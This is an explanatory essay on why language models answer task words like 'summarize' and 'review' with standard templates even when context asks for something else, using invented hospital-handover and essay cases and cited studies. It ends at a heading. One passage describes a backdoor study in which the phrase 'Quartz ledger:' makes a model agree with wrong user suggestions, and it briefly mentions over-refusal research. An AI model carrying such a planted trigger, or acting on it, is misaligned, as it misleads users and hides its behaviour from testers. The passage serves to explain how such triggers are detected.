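# How words like "summarize" and "review" trigger standard responses in language models, and why context can fail to override them

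## When a request names one task and its context calls for another

A language model is a program that continues text, and people direct it mostly with ordinary verbs such as "summarize", "review", "translate" and "explain". In the model's training text, the same kind of response tends to follow each verb, so the model learns a standard way to answer each one. The standard response is usually what the person wanted. The model gets it wrong when the rest of the request gives the verb a more specific purpose and it still gives the standard response.

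Suppose a hospital has set up an assistant to prepare shift handovers. Its standing instructions are to keep every pending action with its time, because the next nurse will see only what the assistant writes. At seven in the evening, a nurse pastes in the day's log, which contains nine pending actions, and types "Summarize this." The model returns a fluent overview of the patient's day that omits two of them, a blood test due at nine and a call to the pharmacy at half past ten. The overview contains nothing false and would be a decent summary for a reader who had the log, but the next nurse doesn't have it and so has no way to notice that anything is missing.

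A real handover exists in large part to pass on pending actions. *AI-Based Structured Information Extraction From Synthetic Nursing Handover Transcripts* lists them among the information passed between shifts, and links incomplete communication at handover to delays, duplicated work and preventable harm. The grading rubric in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a paper on AI-written clinical notes, fails a note for one critical omission but does not penalize brevity. By that standard, the invented overview is not at fault for being short. Hospitals that use language models for handovers already take precautions against such omissions. In *Integrating a Large Language Model to Streamline Nursing Handover Documentation*, a team in Taiwan wrote a separate prompt for each section of the handover and treated extracting information and summarizing text as different tasks. *Structured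 State Reconciliation for Human-AI Task Handover* (2026) cites a multi-hospital deployment that saved time with tightly constrained prompts and required a nurse to verify the model's output.

In a second invented case, with lower stakes, an applicant pastes in a scholarship essay and the application rules, which allow at most 650 words and no names of referees. She writes that she is happy with the prose and only wants to know whether the essay breaks a rule, then asks for a "review". The model praises her opening, calls the third paragraph weak and offers a rewrite, but doesn't count the words.

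### Cue, template and framing

A *cue* is a local feature of a prompt, such as a word, number or format, that usually appeared with one kind of response in training. A *task word* is a cue that names a task, such as "summarize" or "review". A *task template* is the standard procedure and form of response that a model has learned for a cue. The template for "summarize" is to pick out the main points and join them in short prose, and the template for "review" is to give strengths, weaknesses and suggestions. *Framing* is information elsewhere in the prompt about who the response is for, how it will be used, or what a word means in that prompt. In the hospital example, the framing is the passage about the next nurse and the pending actions, and in the applicant's message it is her remark about the rules. A *template error* is a response that follows the task template when the framing calls for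 a different response.

Both invented responses are template errors, though they look quite different. The handover lacks something its reader needs, while the essay review is full of things its reader did not ask for and omits the one answer she wanted.

A template error can occur only when a request comes with context about what the user needs. If the nurse had pasted the same log into a chat window with no other context, an overview with seven of the nine actions might have been a poor summary, but it would not have contradicted anything she had said. Much everyday disappointment with summaries probably comes from requests that lack this context. *Information Satisfaction* (2026) argues that a summary is valuable only to the extent that it helps a particular reader reach a particular goal, and observes that people rarely state either one in their requests. This section is about requests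 that do state the reader or the goal.

Models learn the link between a cue and its response from training data, and the link need not make sense. In *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data*, Wang, Dravid and colleagues (2026) showed this with Olmo-3-7B, a small model whose training text is public. In one stage of that text, 83% of the synthetic examples of step-by-step reasoning began with "Okay". The researchers replaced "okay" with "chicken" throughout and retrained the model. When they started its answers with "Chicken", it solved 37.2% of the problems in MATH-500, a standard set of maths questions, compared with 2.4% for a model trained on the unedited text and given the same opening. The same method worked for an instruction in the prompt. When they replaced "step by step" with "duck duck goose" in the training text, accuracy with the request "Think duck duck goose"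 rose from 6% to 17%, about level with "Think step by step" at 15%. Repeated association was enough to give a phrase its effect. A word like "summarize" has both a learned association and an ordinary meaning. The two agree in most requests, so it is hard to tell from a model's response which one it depends on.

Template errors resemble some other model errors. Models sometimes refuse harmless requests because they contain alarming words, a pattern that *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) and *Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) examine. Models also sometimes perform a task that appears in the text they were asked to process. Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2025) named this error instructional distraction in *LLMs can be easily Confused by Instructional Distractions*.

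### From a request to a response

A model reads and writes *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. Given the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token; the software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the step. The *prompt* is everything the model receives before it begins to write. Because each token depends on the ones before it, the opening of a response has a hold on the rest. Wang and colleagues write this as a product:

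p(opening, continuation | prompt) = p(opening | prompt) × p(continuation | prompt, opening)

In one set of experiments, fixing only the first two tokens of Olmo-3-7B's answers raised its MATH-500 accuracy from 42% to 78%. The experiments didn't test summaries, but if a handover opens with "The patient had a stable day", the next sentence is presumably most likely to be more overview, and a dated list of nine items is less likely than it was before that opening.

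Chat systems divide the prompt into messages with different senders. The *system prompt* holds the application builder's standing instructions, and the *user message* is what the person types. OpenAI (2024) renamed the builder's role "developer", but the older name is still common. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* makes the same distinction between operators, who build products on the model, and users. In the hospital example, the framing is in the system prompt and the task word is in the user message, whereas the applicant wrote both the framing and the task word herself.

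Each stage of training can shape a task template. In *pretraining*, a model learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text but has no particular tendency to be helpful. *Instruction tuning* trains it further on requests paired with good responses. In *preference training*, people or other models compare alternative responses to a request, and the training makes the kind they prefer more likely.

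When a model computes the next token, it uses *attention* to combine information from the tokens before it, with weights that depend on what those tokens are. Many small units, called attention heads, each compute their own weighted mix. Through attention, the word "Summarize" and the hospital's sentence about pending actions both influence the same prediction. Attention has no built-in rule that gives the sentence priority over the word, so if a model does give it priority, it learned to do so in training.

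To measure how such influences combine, researchers often use *log-odds*, the logarithm of the ratio of two probabilities. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Says Walk*, put a simple question to seven models: the car needs a wash, the car wash is 100 metres away, should I walk or drive? (One has to drive, since the car must be there.) Their score was

s = log p(walk) − log p(drive)

so that zero means even odds and a positive score favours walking. Six of the seven models preferred walking in all six wordings of the question, with average scores between +2.2 and +13.8. Translated back into ratios, that runs from about nine to one up to nearly a million to one in favour of the wrong answer.

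Log-odds are convenient because independent pieces of evidence can be added together. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that an overview and a complete list start out equally likely, that the word "summarize" multiplies the odds of an overview by 20, and that the hospital's framing divides them by 8. The log-odds are then 3.0 − 2.1 = 0.9, so the overview is still favored by 2.5 to 1. The framing lowered those odds from 20 to 1, but the next nurse couldn't tell that from receiving an overview.

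### Other failures with the same symptom

At least four other failures can produce the same overview with the same two actions missing, and each needs a different fix. Small experiments that change one thing in the prompt and keep the rest fixed can tell these failures apart. Li and colleagues' benchmark of 100 everyday decisions is a good example. The two versions of each scenario differ by a single fact, such as "couch" instead of "lamp", which reverses the sensible choice, and their lengths differ by only a quarter of a word on average. Since models choose tokens partly at random, each version also needs several runs.

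**The model cannot do the other task.** The log may be so full of abbreviations that the model fails to recognise two of the entries as pending actions. One way to check is to keep the system prompt and the log but replace "Summarize this" with "List every pending action with its time." If the model returns seven items, the problem is in reading the log, and rewording the request won't help. If it returns all nine, it can do the task, and something about "Summarize this" prevented it from doing so. However, the new request also repeats part of the framing, which could account for the improvement. A neutral request such as "Here is today's log" avoids this problem. If it also yields nine items, the word "summarize" is the likely cause.

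A model's failure under one wording is weak evidence that it can't do the task. Yang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Shared Lexical Task Representations Explain Behavioral Variability In LLMs*, asked Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, for the antonyms of the same set of words, changing only the form of the prompt. Accuracy differed by up to a factor of four.

**The framing got lost in a long prompt.** A ward's log can run to many pages. *Instruction Capacity* (2026) cites a finding by Liu and colleagues that models answer questions best when the relevant item is at the beginning or end of a long input, and noticeably worse when it is in the middle. The pattern for instructions is less regular. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) reports no consistent relation between an instruction's position and compliance in lists of ten. *Instruction Capacity* discusses much longer lists, where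 models follow late instructions clearly less well than early ones at around 150 to 200 instructions, and errors spread evenly beyond that. A hospital's system prompt is more likely to contain ten instructions than two hundred.

Repeating the framing next to the request often helps. In *The Compliance Gap* (2026), compliance with an identical instruction ranged from 26% when it appeared in a tool's description to 65% when the prompt repeated it. But repetition also gives the framing more weight, which would reduce template errors as well, so an improvement doesn't show whether the log's length or the template caused the error. Shortening the log is a better test. The short version would keep the nine pending actions and a few routine entries, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. If the model still omits actions when the prompt fits on half a page, length was not the cause.

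Even then, the word "lost" may be misleading. *Did You Forget What I Asked?* (2026) kept an instruction prominent and in a fixed place, and compliance still fell as the model had more to do at the same time. Extra demands can cause trouble even in a short prompt, so the shortened version should also drop any unrelated formatting rules.

**The model may have obeyed the wrong party.** The hospital wrote the framing and the nurse wrote "Summarize this." A model that gives the latest user message priority over the system prompt might treat her request as overriding the hospital's rule. This would be a failure of *instruction hierarchy*. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes instruction hierarchy, which concerns which instruction prevails when sources of different priority conflict, from instruction following, which concerns whether a model satisfies a given instruction. Developers try to train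 models to follow an order of priority. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets out a "chain of command" for reconciling instructions. According to *Position, Role or Label?* (2026), the gpt-oss models learned to put system messages above developer messages, and developer messages above user messages.

*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) set system prompts against user messages in eight models and found that some favoured the system prompt, some favoured the user, and for some the channel made no difference. *A Closer Look at System Prompt Robustness* (2025) found that models fail to follow system prompts even when nobody is trying to subvert them. So whenever the framing comes from a system prompt, it is worth testing whether rank explains the failure. In the test, the nurse writes both the framing and the task word, saying first that every pending action must stay in, with its time, and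 then "Summarize this." If actions still disappear, rank cannot be the reason, because both instructions come from the same person. The applicant's request already had this form, so it is the clearer example of a template error. If the pending actions now stay in, distance may be the reason instead of rank, since the framing has also moved closer to the request. The shortened log can separate the two explanations.

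The benchmark in *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) tests each higher-priority instruction alone and then with a contradictory lower-priority one. The drop in compliance between the two runs measures the effect of the conflict. In the hospital example, the run without conflict would include the system prompt and the log but no request from the nurse.

Someone with access to a model's training data can teach it to change its behaviour when a secret phrase appears. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026) describes an example in which a small model learns to name capital cities correctly even when the user suggests a wrong one. But some of the training examples begin with "Quartz ledger:", and in those the target answer agrees with the user's suggestion, right or wrong. The trained model answers about 88% of ordinary questions correctly,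 as it would have without the tampering, but follows the wrong suggestion nearly every time the phrase is present. Ordinary use does not reveal the phrase, so a tester would have to guess it.

In training, this is not so different from the "chicken" experiment, since a planted trigger is in a sense a cue that somebody installed on purpose. Two checks help distinguish a planted trigger from a template error. If the cause is an ordinary habit, near-synonyms such as "sum this up" or "give me the gist" should produce the same overview, whereas an arbitrary planted phrase would normally have to appear as planted. An ordinary habit should also appear in models from several developers, while tampering affects the model it was done to. Neither check is conclusive, since an attacker could plant several phrases or poison data that many developers share. For an everyday word like "summarize" in a widely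 used model, though, a planted trigger is a remote possibility.

### Which cues the experiments tested

Hardly any of the controlled evidence concerns "summarize" or "review". Li and colleagues varied a distance, Wang and colleagues used "Okay", "Chicken" and a phrase about reasoning, and Yang and colleagues used small tasks such as antonyms and capital cities. *How Language Models Choose Sides* studied conflicts over formatting, vocabulary and style. *MineCEraft* (2026) comes closest to testing task words directly. It compared prompts for construction tasks in the video game Minecraft that differed only in the verb ("build", "create" or "construct") and found that the choice can affect performance, but the three verbs mean roughly the same thing.

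Applying these results to the handover and the essay is therefore an inference. It has some support, because all these cues acquire their effect through training on text and the models are of the same general kind. But a cue that works on one task may not work on another. The phrase "Let's think step by step", known for improving answers in mathematics, made little or no measurable difference to building in *MineCEraft*. The car-wash question also leaves the model to work out the decisive fact, whereas the hospital and the applicant in the invented cases both said what they needed, and a stated requirement should be easier to meet than an unstated one. The failure rate on the car-wash question therefore can't be used to estimate how often a model will omit an action from a handover.

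## What "summarize" and "review" set off, and how training taught it

The best direct evidence on "summarize" comes from science, where a reader can check a summary against the exact claims in the original. Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared the conclusions of 4,900 summaries from ten models with those of the original research abstracts and articles. They looked for three changes. A model might drop the numbers and the study group and make a generic claim, which is one about a whole category ("parental warmth is protective"). It might move a result from the past tense to the present, so that a finding about one sample reads as a general truth. Or it might turn a finding into advice.

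In one of the trials, the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, at both of the weekly doses tested. LLaMA 3.3 wrote that the drug "is an effective and safe treatment option" for such patients, leaving out the doses, the comparison with a placebo and the 26-week period.

Of 100 abstracts from medical journals, 20 already contained a conclusion of one of these kinds. When the researchers simply asked for a summary, 46 of DeepSeek's summaries contained one, as did 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 89 of LLaMA 3.3's. Claude models stayed closer to the originals, with between 19 and 40. Peters and Chin-Yee also compared the models' summaries of 100 full-length articles with those that experts had written for *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The odds of a generalized conclusion were almost five times as high in the models'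 summaries as in the experts'.

Another version of the prompt, which told the models not to introduce any inaccuracies, made things worse. Across the models, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 1.9 times those under the plain request (95% confidence interval 1.11 to 3.26). The number of summaries with generalized conclusions rose from 46 in 100 to 87 for DeepSeek and from 65 to 80 for ChatGPT-4o, but fell slightly for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 31 to 24. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest that mentioning inaccuracy may make it more likely, much as telling people not to think of a pink elephant makes them think of one, but they did not test this. It is easier to explain why the instruction didn't help. Asking for accuracy doesn't specify that the model should keep the past tense or the size of the dose, and a broad claim can look accurate to someone who isn't checking its scope.

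These results describe fairly well what the summary template contains, which is a take-home message in the present tense that leaves out the study's limits. They don't show that the word "summarize" is responsible, because every prompt asked for a summary. The same models might write about research this way whatever the request. The broad claim was also often not the most likely wording. At temperature 0, a setting that makes a model pick its most likely next token, the odds of a generalized conclusion were 76% lower than at a more random setting. And the models are old by now, since the second round of testing took place in March 2025.

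*Not too long do read* (2025) found a related pattern in very short summaries of scientific papers. All but one of the models wrote well over the intended length, and their summaries generally named fewer specific things per word than human ones did. The omissions in the invented hospital handover would fit this pattern, since a blood test due at nine is one such specific thing.

### What a review contains

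*AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (Fichtl, Ellinger and colleagues, 2026) compared human peer reviews with reviews written by GPT-5, Llama 4 and Qwen3. The models reviewed 50 papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and 31 from the journal *Nature Communications*. The most visible difference was length. Human reviewers wrote 454 words on average for the conference, and the models wrote between 1,893 and 3,447. Some of the extra length came from the procedure, since the models filled in each field of the conference's form separately. For the journal, the models wrote one continuous report from a single prompt, and they still wrote 913 to 1,306 words, compared with 550 for humans.

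The template also includes proposed actions and endorsements. The models attached a proposed action to 97–100% of the weaknesses they listed, whereas human reviewers did so for 69%. The prompt didn't require a decision on acceptance, but 47 of Llama's 50 conference reviews contained a phrase such as "highly recommend", "suitable for publication" or "significant contribution". So did 21 of Qwen's, 16 of GPT-5's and 44 of the 192 human reviews. Similarly, the scholarship applicant asked about two rules and received praise and a rewrite.

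Standard responses can have a fixed order as well as fixed contents. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) examined machine-written meta-reviews, which combine several reviews of a paper into a recommendation. After the researchers changed their prompts, half of the new texts still typically opened with "Based on the reviews" and often used lists. The other half were written in paragraphs that followed a set sequence of summary, praise for novelty, reviewers' concerns and a statement about acceptance. According to the study, peer review is already a formulaic genre, but the human texts varied more.

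If a model follows a template, its reviews should also vary little from paper to paper. Żurawicki, Farganus and colleagues (2026), in *PRAIB*, compared 11,000 reviews by five models with human reviews of the same conference papers. In the 2025 data, humans listed an average of 5.6 separate weaknesses, with a standard deviation of 4.4, while GPT-5 listed 10.2, with a standard deviation of 3.1. Relative to the average, the human counts varied more than twice as much. Some of this difference is expected because the human reviews came from many people and the GPT-5 reviews from one model. *Unveiling the Merits and Defects of LLMs in Automatic Review Generation* (2025) avoids this problem by comparing reviews of good papers with reviews of weak ones. It represented the content of each review as a graph of linked ideas. Human reviews had 50% more nodes for weak papers than for good ones, while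 GPT-4o's had 5.7% more.

Some traits that earlier studies found have not lasted. GPT-4o's sections on weaknesses mentioned 59% fewer entities than human ones in that same study, and *Is Your Paper Being Reviewed by an LLM?* (2025), a small comparison of 32 reviews, found that the model's comments were general and didn't refer to earlier work. GPT-5, however, lists nearly twice as many weaknesses as a human reviewer and, according to Fichtl and colleagues, points to particular figures, tables and equations more often. Thin criticism was a fault of particular models, but the tendency to praise has been more persistent, and all five models in Żurawicki and colleagues' study listed more strengths than human reviewers did.

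Telling a model how to review changes the result without removing the pattern. In *Beyond Human-Likeness* (2026), prompting models to act as experts made their critiques more systematic and more formally developed, but not uniformly closer to human ones. Models can also repeat words from the prompt in their reviews. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (2026) compared model and human assessments of research on a scale whose top grade means "world-leading". That phrase appeared often in the models' assessments but never in the human ones.

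Other findings are about how well a model judges papers. On the ICLR papers, human reviewers gave a mean score of 4.3, GPT-5 gave 6.8 and the other two models gave 7.9. *How Closely Do LLM Reviews Align with Human Peer Review?* (2026) tested three models on 300 submissions, and none reproduced the difference in human ratings between papers accepted as posters and those chosen for talks. A reviewer could do well or badly on both tests whether or not it followed the template. But an 8 seems to be part of Llama's standard response, since it gave accepted papers 8.00 on average and rejected ones 8.03, with hardly any spread.

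In all of these studies, the person who asked for a review wanted one. The studies show what the template contains, but not how often it appears when the framing calls for something else.

### How training makes a template

Models first learn their standard response to "summarize" in pretraining. The public text they learn from includes research papers, which often generalize too. Peters and Chin-Yee found generalized conclusions in 108 of their 200 original abstracts. Of these, 88 were among the 100 abstracts from journals such as *Science* and *Nature*, and only 20 were from medical journals. Medical journals tend to prefer the past tense for results, so a model that summarizes a medical abstract in the present tense may just be using the more common style.

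Instruction tuning then ties the form of a request to the form of the target response. *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions* (Alajrami, Tan and Aletras, 2025) reproduces one such request, "Rewrite the given paragraph in a shorter, easier to understand form." A paragraph follows, but the instruction doesn't specify who will read the result or what they need it for. The request comes from GPT4-Alpaca, a dataset of 52,002 examples in which GPT-4 wrote all the responses, so every summary a model sees in it reflects GPT-4's idea of a good one. The paper also cites a finding by Lin and colleagues that instruction tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic words, such as transitions, while the knowledge in a response comes from the untuned model.

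Some simple arithmetic shows why such data gives a model little reason to check the framing. Training reduces a quantity called the *loss*, which for each example is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the target response. Imagine 1,000 requests containing "summarize". In 980 of them the target is a general overview, and in the other 20 the framing calls for something else. Count only the choice between the two kinds of response. A model that ignores the framing can do no better than to give the overview a probability of 0.98 every time, and its average loss is

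−(0.98 × ln 0.98 + 0.02 × ln 0.02) ≈ 0.10

A model that used the framing perfectly would have a loss of zero, so using the framing can reduce the loss by at most 0.10. If half of the requests called for something other than an overview, a model that ignored the framing would have a loss of 0.69, about seven times as high. If all 1,000 called for an overview, ignoring the framing would not increase the loss, and training on these requests would never teach the model to use the framing.

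The numbers are invented, and a real model doesn't start from nothing. Pretraining contains plenty of writing shaped by its reader and purpose, and instruction data can include system prompts with specific demands. But the arithmetic shows how a model can handle nearly all of its training examples correctly and still depend on the task word.

Preference training can strengthen the habit if the people or models comparing responses tend to choose the standard form. Peters and Chin-Yee suspect that raters favour confident, broad statements over precise, hedged ones, which would push summaries towards generalization. Their evidence for this is slight. ChatGPT-4.5, then available only as a research preview, generalized less than most of the other new models, and they inferred that it had received less preference training.

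There is better evidence about how models rate reviews. Fichtl and colleagues asked GPT-5 to grade the conference reviews on a seven-point scale. It gave its own reviews 6.7, Qwen's 5.8 and the human ones 3.5, and it rated the human reviews highest only on conciseness. A developer who used these grades as a training signal would reward long reviews that offer a remedy for every fault. GPT-5 may favor its own style, but that would make the template harder to change.

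A model's template for a review depends on how it was trained. Żurawicki and colleagues tested four general-purpose models and OpenReviewer, a small model with extra training for reviewing papers. On a standard reading-ease scale, where higher scores mean easier text, OpenReviewer's reviews scored 38.3 and human reviews 39.1, while the general-purpose models scored between 13.7 and 21.3. OpenReviewer was also the closest to humans in the number of strengths and weaknesses it listed. All five models received the same request, so the word "review" alone can't explain the style of the general-purpose reviews.

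### When the form of a sentence gives away the answer

In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) built a dataset in which a superficial feature of the prompt, its *syntactic template*, predicted the right kind of answer. They then measured how much models came to rely on it. A syntactic template is a sequence of parts of speech that occurs frequently in a body of text. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, name, past participle. A syntactic template is a cue in the prompt, unlike a task template, which is a way of responding.

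A pattern τ becomes a misleading clue to a subject area d when it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

P(τ | d) ≫ P(τ)

By Bayes' rule, this is equivalent to P(d | τ) ≫ P(d), which means anyone who notices the pattern can guess the subject without reading the words.

The researchers took pairs of names, such as a place and its country or a book and its author, from a collection of facts derived from Wikipedia. They gave each relation its own deliberately vague sentence pattern. For countries, a training sentence might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France", which doesn't use the word "country". They then fine-tuned OLMo-2 models of three sizes on 21,606 such examples and prompted them to complete new sentences with the second name in a pair.

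Some test sentences used the relation's own pattern, and others used the pattern of a different relation. Each came in five versions, from the exact training wording to nonsense with the same parts of speech. The table gives the share of correct completions for the largest instruction-tuned model, which has 13 billion parameters.

| Version | Example of the wording for countries | Relation's own pattern | Another relation's pattern |
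|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | "is generally understood to have a fundamental association with" | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonyms | "is broadly accepted to have a significant connection to" | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonyms | "is specifically perceived to lack a superficial detachment with" | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Paraphrase | "a fundamental association exists between" | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Nonsense | "operates bleakly frozen to squeeze every purple happiness under" | 0.13 | 0.24 |

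With the exact wording, switching to another relation's pattern lowered this model's score by 0.54. The drop ranged from 0.41 to 0.57 across all three model sizes, with and without earlier instruction tuning.

The wrong answers show that the 7-billion-parameter model used a sentence's pattern to determine which question to answer. When a sentence about Catalonia used the pattern for "what kind of thing is this?", the model completed it with "province" instead of "Spain". For the French department of Tarn-et-Garonne, it gave "river".

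"Province" is a reasonable completion, though, because the wording was too vague to indicate that the answer should be a country. The drop in accuracy therefore shows that a learned cue will determine which task a model performs when the prompt contains little else to go on. The prompt in the hospital example, however, included an explicit purpose.

The row of antonyms is weaker evidence than it seems that the model ignores a reversal of meaning, because its score mixes sentences that reverse the meaning with sentences that don't. In the example for countries, "lack" and "detachment" cancel each other out, so the sentence still says roughly that the two names belong together. Other antonym sentences do reverse the meaning, with phrases such as "rarely connects to". In the nonsense row of the controlled experiment, the right pattern filled with nonsense rarely produced the right answer. That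 result is a useful check on the paper's most striking example, in which a model answers "France" to "Quickly sit Paris clouded?"

Shaib and colleagues then looked for the same dependence in models they had not trained. They used parts of FlanV2, an instruction dataset that puts many examples into a fixed set of prompt wordings. They tried every wording for each example, and counted those that led a model to the right answer as familiar to it and the rest as unfamiliar. They then replaced words in both groups with synonyms and tested again. In a task about whether a tweet was positive, negative or neutral, OLMo-2-7B got 85% right with synonyms of the familiar wordings and 48% with synonyms of the unfamiliar ones. GPT-4o fell from 69% to 36%. Llama 4 Maverick scored 33% on both.

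One task was summarizing news articles, and an answer counted as correct if it shared enough word pairs with a reference summary. GPT-4o fell from 81% to 38% on this task, and OLMo-2-7B fell from 53% to 36%. This suggests that small changes in how someone asks for a summary affect the result. However, all the wordings asked for the same task, so a drop means that the model summarized less well rather than that it did a different task.

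Sorting the prompts probably creates some of the gap, because a wording that worked or failed for an example, for whatever reason, will tend to do the same after a synonym or two is swapped in. The researchers call the results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative, because OLMo-2 was the only model they could confirm had trained on these data. They didn't test reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The controlled experiment provides firmer evidence, showing that fine-tuning can create this kind of dependence in models that had already been extensively trained.

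### Are templates a fault at all?

A template may just be a good default. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) lists the findings behind the view that models have largely solved summarization, including that people often prefer model-written summaries to human ones and that the models' summaries contain fewer fabrications. The review template also has merits. In Fichtl and colleagues' data, a GPT-5 review of a conference paper covered about half of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had collectively raised, while a single human reviewer covered about a quarter. The advantage largely disappears after adjusting for length, but an author who wants to know everything that might be wrong with a paper may not mind a long review. Most authors would also prefer a review that suggests remedies.

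Templates are useful because most requests state no purpose and a model still has to respond. Peters and Chin-Yee acknowledge that even generalization can help, because members of the public want to know what a result means for them. But a doctor choosing a treatment needs the dose and the study group. A summary that suits one of these readers can mislead the other, and the model can identify its reader only from how the request is framed. Peters and Chin-Yee didn't give the models a role or name a reader, so their results show the default but not how easily framing would change it.

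The objection is weaker when the prompt states the purpose. An overview doesn't serve a hospital that has asked for every pending action, even if most people like overviews. Training can make the default more reliable for everyone else without making the model better at noticing exceptions. In the arithmetic above, a model could be right 98% of the time by always writing an overview.

### Varying the instructions

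If models learn to depend on wording because the wording in their training data is so regular, then less regular data might help. Alajrami and colleagues tried an extreme version of this with three combined instruction datasets, 122,806 examples in all. They damaged the instructions in six ways: removing function words such as "the", shuffling some words, deleting words, replacing words, inserting words, and adding spelling mistakes. They left the target responses unchanged. They then fine-tuned four base models, from 7 to 72 billion parameters, on mixtures with anywhere from none to all of the instructions damaged, and tested them on both clean and damaged questions.

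The gains were small and uneven. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, Llama-3.1-70B scored 71.4% on damaged questions after training on clean instructions and 72.8% after training on damaged ones. Training on damaged instructions also gave it a slightly higher score on clean questions, 78.6% compared with 78.1%. For Qwen-2.5-72B, the kind of training made almost no difference.

Before any instruction tuning, Qwen-2.5-7B scored 54.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, when all the questions were damaged. Training on clean instructions lowered this to 50.6%, and a mixture with half of the instructions damaged brought it back to 54.8%. Clean instruction tuning seems to have made the model more dependent on tidy wording, and including damaged instructions seems to have reversed that effect. The other three models show no such drop on that test, so this is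 weak evidence. Scores on the third benchmark, a set of school maths problems, are hard to interpret because Qwen-2.5-7B fell from about 80% to 13% when a quarter of the questions were damaged, then did better as the share of damaged questions rose.

In a smaller experiment in the same paper, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B on GPT4-Alpaca with the words of every instruction in random order. The model scored 62.3% on BIG-Bench Hard, compared with 60.9% after training on the intact instructions, a difference within the noise. Word order had evidently contributed very little. The researchers note that the model could probably infer the task from the text that came with the instruction. A model can learn from this kind of data without reading the instructions closely, so training on it can't be expected to teach close reading.

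Certain words still mattered after Llama-3.1-70B was trained entirely on damaged instructions. The model could pick the sentence with the correct order of adjectives when the question contained spelling mistakes. But it chose the wrong answer to another question in which "following" replaced "correct", and it also failed when "sentence" and "order" were missing.

Training on this sort of noise teaches a model to respond as usual when the wording is unusual. That helps people who type badly, but avoiding template errors requires nearly the opposite skill, responding differently to a familiar word. Shaib and colleagues recommend more varied sentence patterns within each subject area, so that no single pattern identifies the subject. That alone wouldn't teach a model to take the framing into account, because every wording of "summarize" could still lead to the same overview.

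To teach a model to use context, training examples have to vary the response while keeping the request the same. A training set might contain the same ward log twice, each time with the request "Summarize this." In one copy, the system prompt says that the next nurse will see only the summary, and the target response lists all nine pending actions with their times. In the other, the system prompt says that the reader is a manager who wants to know how busy the day was, and the target response is a short overview. Only the system prompt differs between the two inputs, so a model has to use it to get both responses right.

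## How a model infers the task from conflicting evidence

A nurse who types "Summarize this" could want any of several things, and the model has to choose one based on the text it receives. One influential account describes this as inference about a hidden task. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie et al., 2021) developed the account to explain in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from a few examples in its prompt. Given "Albert Einstein was German", "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" and "Marie Curie was", GPT-3 tends to continue with "Polish", although its developers never explicitly trained it to learn from examples.

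The explanation starts from the fact that documents hang together. A short biography on Wikipedia typically moves from a name to a nationality to an occupation, so a model that recognises what kind of document it is reading can predict the next words better. Xie and colleagues call this hidden property a concept. If there is a finite list of concepts, the model's prediction is a sum over all of them:

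p(output | prompt) = Σ p(output | concept, prompt) × p(concept | prompt)

Each example in the prompt is more likely under some concepts than under others. As examples accumulate, p(concept | prompt) concentrates on the concept that fits them best, and the model has in effect selected a task. Xie and colleagues proved that this works for an idealised model that matches its training distribution exactly, provided the right concept is distinct enough from the others. They also trained small models on synthetic text with hidden concepts. These models learned in context, and this ability depended on the training text having those concepts.

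The theory covers examples rather than verbs, so extending it to "summarize" requires assuming that a task word is also an observation, more likely under some tasks than others. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) builds this assumption into its model of prompts. It mentions a speaker of Indian English who writes "please revert with the numbers" to mean "please reply", although "revert" mostly means "undo" in the coding data that models learn from.

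### The handover in odds

Suppose that only two tasks are possible in the hospital example, a full handover and a general summary. Bayes' rule then says how the request should change the odds:

odds after the request = odds from the framing × p("summarize" | handover) / p("summarize" | general summary)

The numbers in this example are invented. The hospital's system prompt favours a full handover by 20 to 1. "Summarize" appears in 60% of requests for a general summary but only 2% of requests for a handover, because people who want a handover usually call it one. The word therefore favours a general summary by 30 to 1. The combined odds of a handover are 20 to 30, a probability of 40%.

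If a general summary is 60% likely to be the intended task and a handover 40%, a model that always picks the likelier task would write the summary every time, while one that samples in proportion to those probabilities would write the handover four times in ten. In both cases, the opening of the response then counts as further evidence for the task the model has begun.

The calculation so far gives the framing its full weight. A model that has learned to give system prompts little weight might discount it. If the framing's 20 to 1 odds in favour of the handover shrink to their square root, about 4.5 to 1, the handover's probability drops to about 13%. In log-odds, the framing's contribution halves from 3.0 to 1.5, while the word still contributes 3.4 in the other direction.

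Suppose the hospital adds the line "On this ward, 'summarize' means write the handover." A nurse who wants a handover is then as likely to type the word as someone who wants a general summary. The likelihood ratio for the word becomes 1 to 1, so the odds stay at 20 to 1 in favor of a handover, which is a probability of about 95%.

So a strong enough cue can outweigh framing that the model uses only as evidence, but redefining the cue weakens the cue itself. This works even if the model isn't fully convinced by the definition. If it assigns only a 10% probability to the definition being in force, the probability of "summarize" appearing in a request for a handover is 0.1 × 60% + 0.9 × 2% = 7.8%. The word then favours a general summary by 7.7 to 1 instead of 30 to 1, and the probability that the user wants a handover is 72%.

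### Redefining a word

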